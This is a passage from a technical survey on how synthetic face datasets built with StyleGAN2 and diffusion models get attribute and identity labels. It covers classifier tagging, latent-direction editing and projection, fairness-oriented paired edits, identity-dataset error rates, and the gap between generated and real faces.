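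A hand-checked sample is more reliable. The builder draws, say, 200 of the 2,000 tagged images at random, mixes them with untagged ones, and shows them to several people who cannot see the tags. In the example above, they would confirm about 52 of the 200, or 26%, with a margin of error of about six points, which is precise enough to show that most of the tags are wrong. With only 2,000 tagged images, the builder could also check them all and keep the 520 or so that pass.

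Finding the members that the classifier missed is harder. Only about 70 of the 48,000 untagged images belong to the group, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two. Sorting the untagged images by the classifier's score and checking those just below the cut-off is more efficient.

The formula works well for a common attribute. Teo and colleagues applied it to the gender balance of their StyleGAN2 faces, which human labellers had put at 64.2% female. A classifier that was right on 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men gave 61.0%. The correction, (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017), gives 63.8% and cuts the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. They measured the classifier's accuracy on real photographs and found it close to its accuracy on generated ones. The two accuracies may differ more when the generator and the classifier were trained on very different photographs. The correction also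 changes only the estimated share, so mislabelled images keep their wrong labels.

Mekonnen's counts may be a real example of the rare-group problem. The classifier labelled 9.75% of 10,000 randomly generated faces as Indian. Pries and colleagues, using a different classifier on untruncated faces from the FFHQ model, found 1.0%. The categories account for some of the difference, because Pries and colleagues had separate ones for Latino and Middle Eastern faces and Mekonnen had only "Others". But if the true share were 1%, a classifier that wrongly labelled about 9% of non-Indian faces as Indian would produce almost the same figure as Mekonnen's.

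### Asking people

Human annotators are slower and cost more than automatic classifiers, but they do not need a training set, and their shared impression is the closest thing to a correct label for a generated face. Raman, ELKarazle and Then (2023), in *Artificially Generated Facial Images for Gender Classification Using Deep Learning*, labelled StyleGAN faces this way. Three people judged each image by its overall appearance and a list of features, such as jaw shape and facial hair. This produced 4,841 faces labelled female and 6,168 labelled male.

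Raman and colleagues first removed distorted images and the faces of toddlers, whose gender they thought impossible to tell. They also allowed only two labels, which they acknowledge limits the classifier on people who look gender-neutral. Both decisions make labelling easier but leave the dataset without the faces that are hardest to classify by gender. Giving annotators a list of features to judge by has a similar effect. If they decide by jawline and beard, the label records only those features, and a classifier trained on it will probably be worst on women with strong jaws and men with soft ones.

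Annotators also have biases, and majority voting can hide them. If three annotators all tend to judge women to be older than comparable men, their labels may agree and still be biased. When annotators disagree, their individual labels are worth keeping, because majority voting gives the same label to a face that two people call surprised and one calls afraid as to a face that all three call surprised.

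### Editing the latent code

The third route produces the label and the image together. The builder finds a direction in the latent codes that changes one attribute, pushes a code along it, and labels the new face by the push. Shen and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

1. Generate a large sample and score every face with an attribute classifier. They used 500,000 faces, partly because people with glasses are rare.
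2. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The classifier is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age, so these drop out.
3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the latent codes of the high-scoring faces from those of the low-scoring ones. They used 70% of the selected faces for fitting and the rest for checking. The unit normal n is the arrow of length one that points straight out of this boundary, towards "old" or "smiling".
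4. Take any code z and generate G(z + αn) and G(z − αn). The number α sets how far the code moves. The first image should show more of the attribute and the second less.

Multiplying n and z entry by entry and adding the results gives n·z, which measures which side of the boundary a code lies on and how far away it is. For random codes, n·z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than five units from the boundary. An edit that moves a code much further than that produces a face unlike any the generator would make from a random code, and the face no longer looks like the same person.

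*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reports how well such boundaries match the classifier's labels in Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN.

| Attribute | Agreement on clear cases | Agreement on random faces |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned left or right | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
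| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The first column covers only faces with very high or very low scores. For ordinary faces, the label given by the code's side of the age boundary differs from the classifier's label a quarter of the time, partly because the classifier has to give every middle-aged face one of two labels. Labelling by construction is safest when the edit ends well away from the boundary, but a dataset built that way will have many obviously old and young faces and few in between. In StyleGAN, boundaries separated the faces better in the space of w, the vector that the mapping network computes from z, than in the space of z.

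Edits can also fail to produce the intended attribute. Mekonnen fitted a direction for each perceived race and added it to random codes, 1,000 per group. The race classifier placed only 42.3% of the faces edited towards "Asian" in that group, 63.3% of those edited towards "Black" and 25.9% of those edited towards "Indian". These shares are much higher than the 8.8%, 4.5% and 9.75% from random sampling. But if Mekonnen had labelled each image with the intended group, most of the Asian and Indian labels would not have matched the classifier's. Mekonnen instead discarded the images that didn't match. This filter can miss errors because the same classifier supplied the labels used to fit the directions, so if it systematically misclassifies a group, neither step would reveal the error.

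### Why adding glasses ages a face

Attributes that are correlated in the training photographs are usually correlated in the latent codes too. In CelebA-HQ, the celebrity dataset used to train the Progressive GAN, older men are more likely to wear glasses. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* measured the overlap between attribute directions, which are unit normals, as the dot product n1·n2. This is zero when two directions are at right angles and one when they are identical. The overlap was 0.38 for glasses and age, 0.52 for glasses and gender, and 0.49 for age and gender. Smiling overlapped with the other attributes by 0.10 at most.

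Moving a code three units towards "glasses" therefore also moves it 3 × 0.38 = 1.1 units towards "old" and 3 × 0.52 = 1.6 units towards "male". Both changes are substantial, since codes spread by only about one unit in any direction. If someone built a glasses dataset this way and labelled only the glasses, that label would also partly reflect age and gender.

The remedy is to remove the unwanted part of the direction before using it. To change attribute 1 while holding attribute 2 still, the builder moves along

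n1 − (n1·n2) n2

Subtracting (n1·n2)n2 from n1 to get the new direction is called a projection. The dot product of the new direction with n2 is n1·n2 − (n1·n2)(n2·n2). Since n2 has length one, n2·n2 is 1 and the two terms cancel. Moving a code along the new direction therefore doesn't change its distance from the second boundary.

Keeping two attributes fixed takes more care than keeping one fixed. The age and gender directions overlap by 0.49, so subtracting the age part and the gender part of the glasses direction separately removes some of the age part twice. With the overlaps above, the result would lean towards "young" by 0.25, and adding glasses would make people look younger. The right method is to subtract the glasses direction's projection onto the plane that contains both the age and gender directions.

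The projection has several limits, most notably in StyleGAN's w space. Shen and colleagues found that nearly all the boundaries there were already at right angles, so the projection subtracts almost nothing. Yet faces edited to look older in w could still acquire glasses. The 2019 paper attributes this to StyleGAN having learned an age direction that included glasses and happened to be at right angles to the separate direction for glasses. A small overlap between two directions in w is therefore poor evidence that the attributes are independent. Projecting and editing in z did separate age from glasses, though large edits in z are more likely to change other attributes, such as skin colour.

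Projection also preserves only the attributes the dataset builder lists. When Shen and colleagues added glasses while keeping age and gender constant, the hair in one example blended into the background, because no listed direction represented hair or background. The method also treats the boundary as flat, which becomes less accurate the further a latent code moves.

A builder can also contain an edit by changing w in only some of the StyleGAN generator's 18 layers, since each layer receives w separately. When Shen and colleagues applied the gender edit to only the third and fourth layers, the gender score rose by 0.44, compared with 0.45 when they edited every layer. Head pose depended mostly on the first two layers. The last ten layers, which control colour and fine texture, had almost no effect on any of the five attributes, so a builder can leave them unchanged to preserve skin and hair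 colour.

The simplest check on any edit is to rerun all the attribute classifiers on the edited faces, including those for attributes that were supposed to stay the same. When Shen and colleagues did this with the Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but raising the age barely changed the glasses score. Testing only the age edit would therefore miss the link between the two attributes.

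### Paired edits for fairer classifiers

Side effects matter most when the edited faces are meant to break a correlation. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted to train classifiers for attributes such as smiling or wearing a hat that worked equally well on men and women. In CelebA, many of these attributes correlate with gender, and a classifier can exploit the correlation. The researchers therefore generated pairs of faces that match on the target attribute but differ in perceived gender.

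They used a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA. From 10,000 generated faces, labelled by ordinary classifiers, they fitted one boundary for the target, with unit normal w_t, and one for gender, with unit normal w_g and offset b_g. For each random code z, the partner's code is

z′ = z − 2 · [(w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²)] · [w_g − (w_g·w_t) w_t]

The last bracket is the projection described above, so the move does not change the target score. The fraction sets the length of the move so that the gender score reverses its sign but keeps its size. For example, a face slightly on the male side becomes one slightly on the female side.

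Both faces then need a target label. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the partner the label that a classifier had assigned to the original. They reasoned that the original more often belongs to a better-represented combination of attributes, on which the classifier is probably more accurate. Taking the labels from the boundary in the latent codes instead lowered average precision, an overall accuracy score, from 82.6 to 79.8. Discarding every pair in which the classifier gave the two faces different labels lowered it to 82.1. Both alternatives also left a larger gap between men and women.

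In the main experiment, they trained some classifiers on 162,770 CelebA photographs alone and others on the same photographs plus 160,000 generated pairs. The table shows average precision and the gender gap, which is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier misses an attribute that is present. The three rows follow their review of CelebA's labels.

| Target attributes | Average precision, photographs only | With pairs | Gender gap, photographs only | With pairs |
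|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled (6) | 66.3 | 65.2 | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Label depends on gender (6) | 78.6 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Label independent of gender (14) | 83.9 | 83.0 | 16.7 | 13.9 |

The gap narrowed by two to five points, while precision fell by about one point. The 95% intervals on the gaps extend three to five points on each side, so no single row is conclusive. The stronger evidence for a real effect is that the gap shrank in all three rows and two other fairness measures also improved.

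The pairing seems to be essential. When the researchers added only unpaired faces, the gender gap on the validation photographs was 19.7, compared with 16.1 for the full method. Adding unpaired faces gave worse results on the fairness measures than using no generated faces. Random samples from a GAN have label errors and repeat the skew of the photographs it was trained on, so adding more of them makes the problem worse.

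Simpler methods sometimes reduced the gap more than paired edits did. Giving more weight in training to photographs from under-represented combinations, with no generated images, cut the average gap to 5.7, compared with 16.7 for paired edits. However, its average precision was lower (79.6 against 81.5), and by one measure it may have pushed the bias in the opposite direction. For strongly skewed attributes, combining separate classifiers for each gender left a gap of 14.9, against 23.9 for paired edits. Paired edits were more competitive when the skew was mild.

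For attributes whose labels depend on gender, one shared target boundary may fit both genders badly. When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted separate boundaries for men and women, the gap for these attributes fell from 21.4 to 17.2 on the validation photographs, and precision did not change.

### When the boundary itself is biased

Fitting the gender boundary for paired edits requires gender labels. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) studied the case where a builder has labels only for the target, such as smiling, and does not know which other attributes correlate with it, in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*.

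If most of the smiling faces in the training data are women, the boundary fitted between smiling and non-smiling faces depends partly on gender. Pushing a face towards "smiling" then also makes it look more female, so the label "smiling" covers both changes. The size of this effect depends on how strongly training penalises large boundary weights. Zhang, He and colleagues used this to find a gender direction without gender labels. They fitted the smiling boundary twice, with a very weak and a very strong penalty, which gave two directions that contain smiling and gender in different proportions. Subtracting a suitable multiple of one from the other cancels the smile and leaves a direction that changes mostly gender.

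To find the right multiple, they edited 100 images in both directions with each of several candidates. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to check whether each face still had or lacked a smile, and kept the candidate that changed the smile least. They also proved that a suitable multiple exists if the target and the unwanted attribute occupy separate coordinates of the latent code and follow bell curves. Real generators meet these assumptions only approximately, so the search with CLIP is needed.

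In the second stage, they made two versions of each training image by moving it random distances in opposite directions along the new axis. They trained a network to produce similar outputs for both versions, so that it would ignore whatever the axis changes. They then fitted the smile classifier on top of this network.

The test used 20,000 CelebA photographs, chosen so that 90% followed the pattern (smiling women and unsmiling men) and 10% broke it. With ordinary training, the classifier was right on 95.4% of smiling women and 70.1% of smiling men in the test set. With the new method, the lowest accuracy for any group rose to 81.9%, and the largest gap between groups fell from 25.3 to 7.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed little, from 88.2% to 88.4%. The best of five competing methods that also used no gender labels reached 77.5% for its lowest-accuracy group. Each figure is an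 average over five runs.

The results for age were much weaker. When the target was "young" and the skew was by gender, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 42.0% to 51.3%, roughly chance level, and the largest gap was still 33.3 points. CelebA's inconsistent labels are a plausible reason. If the annotators judged youth differently in men and women, a classifier that ignores gender cannot reproduce their labels, and some of its apparent errors may be reasonable judgements.

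### Training the generator on class labels

The remaining method is to build the label into the generator. Researchers can train one generator that takes the class as an extra input (a conditional GAN) or a separate generator for each class. Farooq and colleagues trained separate generators. They started from the StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ and continued its training twice, once on pictures of boys and once on pictures of girls. Each run took about three days. Every image from the boys' generator then gets the label "boy" without anyone looking at it.

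The labels depend on whoever sorted the training pictures. These pictures were also synthetic, made with StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and phone apps such as baby-face generators, so nobody could check a child's gender in them either. If some girls were sorted with the boys, the generator would learn to produce girls labelled "boy" at about the same rate, and nobody could spot the mistake from the image. Young children's faces also give few clues to gender, so Raman and colleagues excluded toddlers.

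Farooq and colleagues used edits to label every attribute except gender. They took attribute labels from a commercial Microsoft service, used them to fit directions in the space of w, and turned neutral faces into happy, angry, surprised and sad ones, 96,000 images in total. The expression label on each image records which edit produced it, so a face labelled angry may not look angry if the edit failed. Any mistakes the service made about adults' expressions could also have affected the directions used for children.

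Teo and colleagues list three drawbacks of conditional GANs. Large labelled training sets are scarce, the images and their labels are not always reliable, and each added attribute multiplies the number of classes. Two genders, four age groups and seven expressions make 56 classes. A training set of 12,000 photographs, the size that Maluleke and colleagues used, would average about 214 per class, with fewer in some classes.

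Diffusion models set attributes through text prompts, which can also limit how age and gender are represented. For *SDFD*, Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 varied faces with Stable Diffusion from prompts that listed attributes. Apart from words such as "baby", "boy" and "girl", the prompts set age only indirectly, with terms like "white hair" and "wrinkles", so an older person with neither would be hard to generate. The researchers tried 20 words or phrases for a non-binary gender before settling on four that the model depicted well enough.

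Diffusion models also leave out things that the prompt asked for. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) uses diffusion images to train systems that describe people in street scenes, and it handles these omissions with two kinds of positive label. An attribute that someone has verified in the image gets the ordinary label, and one that only appeared in the prompt gets a different code. Training can then weight generated images separately. StyleGAN2 datasets could easily do something similar by recording whether each label came from a classifier, a person or an edit.

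### Training classifiers on generated faces alone

Two of these datasets have each been used alone to train a gender classifier. Raman and colleagues trained three networks on 80% of their 11,009 StyleGAN faces and tested them on the remaining 20%, on 16,718 photographs from UTKFace, and on 11,000 celebrity photographs from the data-sharing site Kaggle. They report an average accuracy of 94% to 95% for each network and conclude that a classifier trained on generated faces can perform nearly as well as one trained on photographs.

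Raman and colleagues report that their own network misclassified 1,821 photographs in a test on more than 16,000. If that was the UTKFace test, as the size suggests, its accuracy there was about 89%. The average is higher, probably because it includes easier images, such as the posed celebrities and perhaps the held-out generated faces. Most of the misclassified photographs were low in resolution or showed the face from an angle, whereas the generated training faces were all frontal, so the labels may not have been the main weakness. Raman and colleagues also noticed that their generated faces were not ethnically diverse.

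Farooq and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish their synthetic boys from their synthetic girls. Both networks exceeded 99% accuracy in training, then scored 94% and 92% on 500 test images, which appear to be photographs of real children from UTKFace. A drop of five to seven points is modest, but with only 500 images the margin of error is about two points either way, and there are too few images to break the results down by age or perceived race.

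Neither result separates the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by unrealistic images. Researchers who study label errors usually create them on purpose, so that they know which labels are wrong. *DiffInf* (2026), which presents a method for finding and correcting bad examples in facial attribute datasets, picks training images at random and replaces each label with a wrong one chosen uniformly at random. Its standard setting corrupts 30% of the age labels and 20% of the expression labels.

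The errors on generated faces are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A classifier confuses neighbouring age groups far more often than distant ones, and in the worked example above, nearly all the mistakes fell on a single tag. A network can often learn despite random errors because they partly cancel out, but when the same kind of face gets the same wrong label every time, the network learns the mistake. A dataset with a low overall error rate can therefore still train a classifier to consistently mislabel one group, and a builder will find this out only by checking labels separately for each group that matters.

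## Labelling identity: many images of one invented person

An attribute label describes one image, while an identity label marks several images as showing the same person. For generated faces, an identity label is true only in the sense that the images look like one person to human viewers or to a face recognition model. StyleGAN2 does not produce such sets of images by itself, so dataset builders have found several ways to make them with it.

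### Why one image per person is not enough

A face recognition network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. In the most common training method, every person in the training set is a class. Training adjusts the network until each person's embeddings lie close together and far from everyone else's. In use, the system compares the embeddings of two new images by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the system reports a match.

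The network learns to ignore differences between images in the same class, such as changes in angle, lighting and expression. It learns almost nothing from ten near-copies of one picture. Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, expect a model trained on too little variation to reject many true matches in practice. CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real photos, has about 47 images per person.

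StyleGAN2 makes a new face from every random code. Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, note that generating several variations of one identity is not trivial. No part of the code controls identity alone, and the generator's training never rewarded it for showing the same person twice. Changing only the noise added at each layer gives near-copies. Changing the code may alter the shape of the nose as well as the pose.

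### Moving a code along known directions

Colbois and colleagues used editing to make many images of the same invented person. Their Idiap dataset, Syn-Multi-PIE, has 18 images of each of 10,000 such people. It is modelled on Multi-PIE, a collection of studio photographs in which every image has a known camera angle, lighting direction and expression.

They first projected the Multi-PIE photographs into StyleGAN2's w space by searching for the code whose generated image looked most like each photograph. Then, like Shen and colleagues, they fitted boundaries between groups of these codes, such as faces turned left and faces turned right, and used each boundary's unit normal n as an editing direction. Because the photographs are already labelled, this method needs no classifier. The labels also make it possible to estimate how far to move a code, because the average distance d between the boundary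 and the codes of, say, smiling photographs is a reasonable size for a smile.

To create a person, they drew a random code w and neutralised it. For pose and lighting, they moved it onto the boundary:

w − (w·n) n

For expression, they moved the latent code to the typical position of a neutral face and started the variations from there. A smile, for example, is w + (d − w·n) n, which puts every invented person at the same distance on the smiling side, however much the original random face smiled. They made disgust, screaming, squinting and surprise the same way. For pose and lighting, they spaced the edits evenly between the left and right extremes.

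Colbois and colleagues also kept the invented people distinct. Before generating any variations, they compared the embedding of each new reference with those of all earlier ones, and rejected the new reference if any was closer than a set minimum distance.

The procedure does not similarly check that an edited image still looks like its own reference. Colbois and colleagues tested this afterwards, with mixed results. On average, six recognition systems scored the pose and lighting edits at least as similar to their references as equivalent real photographs were to theirs. All four systems based on neural networks scored the expression edits lower than real photographs. But when the researchers inspected the worst failures, the expression edits seemed to preserve identity, while the pose edits had altered facial details enough that the person might have changed. They suspect that FFHQ has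 too few strongly turned faces for StyleGAN2 to generate them well. They did not use human raters, who could have settled which edits produce false labels.

### Splitting the code in two

A second approach changes the generator so that one part of its input controls identity. *Training face verification models from generated face identity data* (Conway, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives StyleGAN2 two random codes of 512 numbers each. The first, z1, is meant to determine who the person is, and the second, z2, everything else. Each code passes through its own layers before the network merges them.

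Nothing in ordinary GAN training would make the codes divide the work this way, so the researchers added penalties. For each training example, the generator made three images:

- an anchor, from a random z1 and a random z2;
- an image with the same z1 and a new z2, which should show the same person in a different pose;
- an image with a new z1 and the same z2, which should show a different person in the same pose.

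Two existing networks measured whether that had happened. One estimated head pose, and the other was ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, trained on photographs from MS-Celeb-1M. The penalties pushed the same person's embeddings together and different people's apart, while pushing the same person's poses apart and different people's together. Conway and colleagues capped the penalties so that they stopped once the codes were sufficiently separate. For identity, this meant an angle between two embeddings below 0.70 radians for the same person or above 1.40 for different people (cosine similarities of about 0.76 and 0.17). The signs in their printed formulas are inconsistent, but this reading fits the stated aim. Without a cap, the generator could lower the penalty further by making every image of a person nearly identical.

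They trained this generator on FFHQ and made 100 images of each of 10,000 invented people. A new ArcFace model trained on these million images scored 83.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of 6,000 pairs of photographs on which guessing scores 50%. The best models trained on photographs at the time scored 99.7%. The first score means about 1,010 wrong answers and the second 18. The 83.1% may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used LFW to decide when to stop training.

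Combining the generated people with a small random selection of photographs from MS-Celeb-1M raised accuracy well above what either achieved alone. With a large enough selection, a model trained only on the photographs did better than one trained on both, so adding the generated faces did harm.

To find out why the generated faces trained a weak model, Conway and colleagues measured how much several image collections differed from LFW. They used FID, which compares general image features, then repeated the calculation with ArcFace embeddings. As a control, they trained an ordinary StyleGAN2 on MS-Celeb-1M.

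| Collection compared with LFW | FID | Distance in ArcFace embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M photographs | 25.0 | 1.35 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, trained on MS-Celeb-1M | 30.2 | 6.77 |
| FFHQ photographs | 105.6 | 2.28 |
| Their dataset, trained on FFHQ | 110.2 | 11.81 |

They blame FFHQ, whose photographs vary less in pose and setting than those in other face collections, and conclude that the generator matters much less. The FID column supports this, since photographs and generated faces from the same source are almost equally far from LFW. The ArcFace distances suggest that the generator matters more. Replacing photographs with generated faces multiplies the distance by about five for both sources, while replacing MS-Celeb-1M with FFHQ multiplies it by only 1.7. Recognition systems use ArcFace embeddings, so training the generator on more varied photographs, as the paper advises, would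 probably solve only part of the problem.

The study's privacy test is also narrower than it looks. Conway and colleagues tested whether a recognition model's confidence reveals who was in its training data. They mixed LFW images with an equal number from MS-Celeb-1M and ranked them by the model's confidence. For the model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 78% of the most confident predictions were for images from that set. For the model trained on generated faces, the figure was 51%, about what chance would give. But the generator was trained on photographs from FFHQ, and MS-Celeb-1M influenced it only through the ArcFace penalty. The test did not look for people in FFHQ.

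### Using real people as classes

The third construction starts from photographs that already have identity labels. *SFace* (Boutros, Huber and colleagues, 2022) trained a class-conditional version of StyleGAN2-ADA on CASIA-WebFace, treating each of its 10,572 people as a class. The generator receives the class label, converted into 512 numbers, alongside the usual random code. The discriminator also receives the label, so it can penalise an image that looks real but doesn't match its class. The researchers then generated 60 images per class, 634,320 in total, by keeping the label fixed and varying the random code.

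The variation in these images comes from the training photographs, which show people at different ages, in bad light and half turned away, so a builder, unlike Colbois and colleagues, doesn't have to list the kinds of variation in advance. But the number of invented people cannot exceed the number of real people in the training set, and the identity labels are weak. Kolf, Rieber and colleagues (2023), in *Identity-driven Three-Player Generative Adversarial Network for Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, explain that this kind of training teaches the generator to produce images typical of a class, which need not all show the same person. A class might mean roughly "dark-haired man in his forties, often photographed at premieres", and many different faces would fit that description.

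The SFace researchers reported that the generated faces can hardly be linked to the real person with the same class label, which they present as a privacy benefit. It also means that the real person's photographs do not guarantee that images sharing a label show the same invented person. Sixty images with one label could all look unlike the original actor and unlike each other.

Kolf and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a third network to the GAN, a recognition model that tries to assign each generated image to its class. The generator gets a better score when the image is easy to assign. They call the result IDnet. In one example class, the average similarity between the first image and the nine others was 0.316 in SFace and 0.467 in IDnet. One GPU generated 500,000 images with this method in under two hours.

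SFace2 uses the same generator as SFace but samples from it differently. In *SFace2*, Boutros, Huber and colleagues (2024) found that codes in w space carry identity information that correlates strongly with recognition embeddings, and they used this to choose codes that would give more recognisable people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the change as a filter on the generator's output. SFace2+ adds back some of the more varied SFace images, and models trained on this mixture score higher than models trained on SFace or SFace2 alone.

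### How much variation a label can bear

SFace2+ is a compromise between making the images of a person too alike and making them too different. If they are too alike, the network doesn't learn how pose, age and lighting change a face. Too much variation means some images no longer look like the person they are labelled as, so training forces the network to treat faces that look like different people as the same person.

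Researchers usually measure the second fault with the equal error rate. A recognition model scores the similarity of many mated pairs (two images with the same identity label) and many non-mated pairs (two images with different labels), and pairs that score above a threshold are accepted as the same person. Raising the threshold rejects more mated pairs and accepts fewer non-mated ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of mated pairs rejected equals the share of non-mated pairs accepted.

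Boutros, Klemt and colleagues (2023), in *ExFaceGAN*, show how directly the two faults trade against each other. They generated 5,000 faces with an ordinary pretrained GAN. For each face, they fitted a boundary in w space between the half of the other faces that a recognition model scored as more similar to it and the half it scored as less similar. They then made new images by moving the code random distances on either side of that boundary, and gave the images from each side their own identity label. One setting limits the distance. With StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, it had this effect:

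| Distance setting | Equal error rate | Mated pairs rejected when 1% of non-mated pairs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0.0059 | 0.37% |
| 30 | 0.0156 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 0.0323 | 7.8% |

The images at 30 and 40 vary visibly more, but their labels are less reliable. Choosing the setting with the lowest equal error rate, 10, would produce a dataset of near-copies.

The equal error rate of real photographs is a better target for a synthetic dataset than zero. Kolf and colleagues measured a rate of 0.062 on CASIA-WebFace, perhaps partly because some of its photographs are mislabelled. They also measured the average variation among the embeddings of one person's images, which was, in ten-thousandths, 8.8 for CASIA-WebFace, 11.5 for IDnet and 14.9 for SFace. SFace's images of one person vary more than real photographs do, and Kolf and colleagues suggest that much of the excess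 comes from images that show somebody else.

Newer generators more often have the opposite fault. *UIFace* (2025) reports that methods which preserve identity well produce too little variety within each identity, because the generator relies too heavily on the identity information it receives. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) handles identity and variety separately. It first chooses identities that are far apart, then uses one technique to vary general attributes and another to produce profile views. *SteerFace* (2026) describes a further problem, that diffusion models working from identity embeddings can learn incidental visual cues in the photographs as part of a person's identity.

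### What an equal error rate of 0.222 means

Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured most of the publicly available datasets in the same way, using a recognition model trained on photographs to score a million mated and a million non-mated pairs from each. The table covers the StyleGAN2 sets described above, along with IDnet, HyperFace (built from carefully spaced embeddings) and Vec2Face (the best publicly available set for training).

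| Dataset | Mean similarity, mated | Mean similarity, non-mated | Equal error rate | Mated pairs rejected when 1% of non-mated pairs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFace | 0.165 | 0.009 | 0.222 | 62.2% |
| SFace2 | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.166 | 58.1% |
| IDnet | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 20.7% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.537 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 23.8% |
| Vec2Face | 0.458 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.8% |
| HyperFace | 0.643 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.6% |

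For SFace, 0.222 means that, with the threshold set to best balance the two kinds of error, the model mistakes more than one in five pairs labelled "same person" for different people, and more than one in five pairs labelled "different people" for the same person. With 60 images per person, each identity has 1,770 pairs, and the model would judge about 390 of them to show different people.

Even that overstates the quality of the labels, because the balanced threshold is extremely lenient. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the threshold is near 0.07, and 22% of pairs showing different people would pass, which is too many for any working system. At a threshold that passes 1% of such pairs, 62% of SFace's mated pairs fail. Kolf and colleagues report an equivalent figure of 8% for CASIA-WebFace.

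The spread of the scores suggests that each SFace identity is closer to a group of people who look vaguely related than to one person with a few images of other people mixed in, so it doesn't follow that 22% of the images are mislabelled. If about a third of SFace's mated pairs were as alike as Vec2Face's and the rest showed unrelated people, the average similarity would be the same, but the scores would be nearly twice as spread out as they are. Deleting the worst images would therefore not leave a clean set.

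The recognition model also makes mistakes, especially on turned or blurred faces, so a failed pair does not prove that the label is false. The conclusion for SFace is still robust, because Kolf and colleagues got 0.216 and 0.226 with two other recognition models.

SFace2's sampling method made images of the same person (mated pairs) more alike than in SFace, but it also made images of different people (non-mated pairs) more alike. The mean similarity of non-mated pairs rose from 0.009 to 0.080. As a result, the share of mated pairs that fail at the 1% threshold fell only from 62.2% to 58.1%.

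HyperFace has the lowest equal error rate in the table, but models trained on it are less accurate than those trained on Vec2Face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think its mated images are too similar to challenge a network. Mated pairs typically have a similarity of around 0.4 in the sets that train the best models. The researchers also found exact duplicates within identities in some sets. Duplicates have a similarity of 1 and lower the equal error rate without giving a network anything new to learn, so a builder should remove them before measuring.

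### Different labels, same face

A dataset can also give different identity labels to faces that look like the same person. Training then pushes the embeddings of these faces apart, and the network can do this only by relying on other differences, such as background or lighting, that it should learn to ignore.

The risk grows quickly with the number of identities. Ten thousand identities form almost 50 million pairs, so if one random pair in 100,000 looked like the same person, the dataset would contain about 500 such pairs. With 100,000 identities, it would contain about 50,000.

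Syn-Multi-PIE has this fault, although it is not evident from the equal error rate of 0.078. Its mated pairs are more alike than Vec2Face's, but its non-mated pairs have a mean similarity of 0.119, the highest in the table. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found very similar images in it with different identity labels. Colbois and colleagues had noticed the same thing among the worst false matches. All of these were between feminine-looking faces, and some looked so similar that a person might also have taken them for one woman. They had applied their minimum distance only to the neutral references, so when two references are just far enough apart to pass, the pose and expression edits can bring their images closer together.

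A larger minimum distance would help, but the rule would then reject more and more of the randomly sampled candidates, and the time needed would grow quickly with the number of identities. The rule also skews the demographics of the dataset. The recognition model that Colbois and colleagues used gave different children similar embeddings, so the rule rejected many of them. Anyone using such a rule should check which groups it rejects most, because it tends to remove those that the recognition model already handles worst.

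ControlFace10k, a diffusion dataset of about 3,300 people, is an extreme case of look-alike identities. Its mated pairs (two images labelled as the same person) have a mean similarity of 0.667, the highest that Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured, so a builder who checked only those pairs would think the labels were excellent. But its non-mated pairs (images labelled as different people) average 0.624, and the equal error rate is 0.408, not far from the 0.5 that random labels would give.

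## Measuring how generated faces differ from real ones

Generated faces are not interchangeable with photographs, even when their labels are reliable. Researchers call the statistical difference between them the distribution gap, or domain gap. It has several parts, and FID, the score most papers report, measures some of them poorly.

### What the gap consists of

The most obvious difference is that generated datasets usually lack rare cases, such as infants, elderly people, strongly turned heads and faces half covered by a hand or a mask. When the training photographs include few such faces, the discriminator has few real examples to compare with the generator's attempts, and the generator is penalized little for drawing them badly or leaving them out. Truncation then removes more of them.

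Ordinary faces can also vary too little, both from one invented person to the next and among the images of a single person.

A less visible difference comes from FFHQ's automatic alignment and cropping, which put the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in every picture. StyleGAN2 reproduces that layout. This does little harm in face recognition, where systems usually align each face before comparing it. It matters more for face detection, because a detector trained only on these images would have no examples of small or off-centre faces to learn from. Developers can shift and shrink the images at random, but this does not restore the shoulders and surroundings that were cropped out.

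Generated images also contain traces that people cannot see, mainly in the finest detail. Software can often pick these out easily.

### Running the images through a quality filter

The easiest measurement is to put generated faces and photographs through the same quality filter and compare what share of each passes. Zhang and colleagues did this when they tested StyleGAN2 for border control. Their filter discarded images in which the eyes were too few pixels apart, the lighting was unsuitable or the head was turned too far. It passed 75% of the photographs from FRGC, a collection made for testing face recognition, but only 58% of the StyleGAN2 images.

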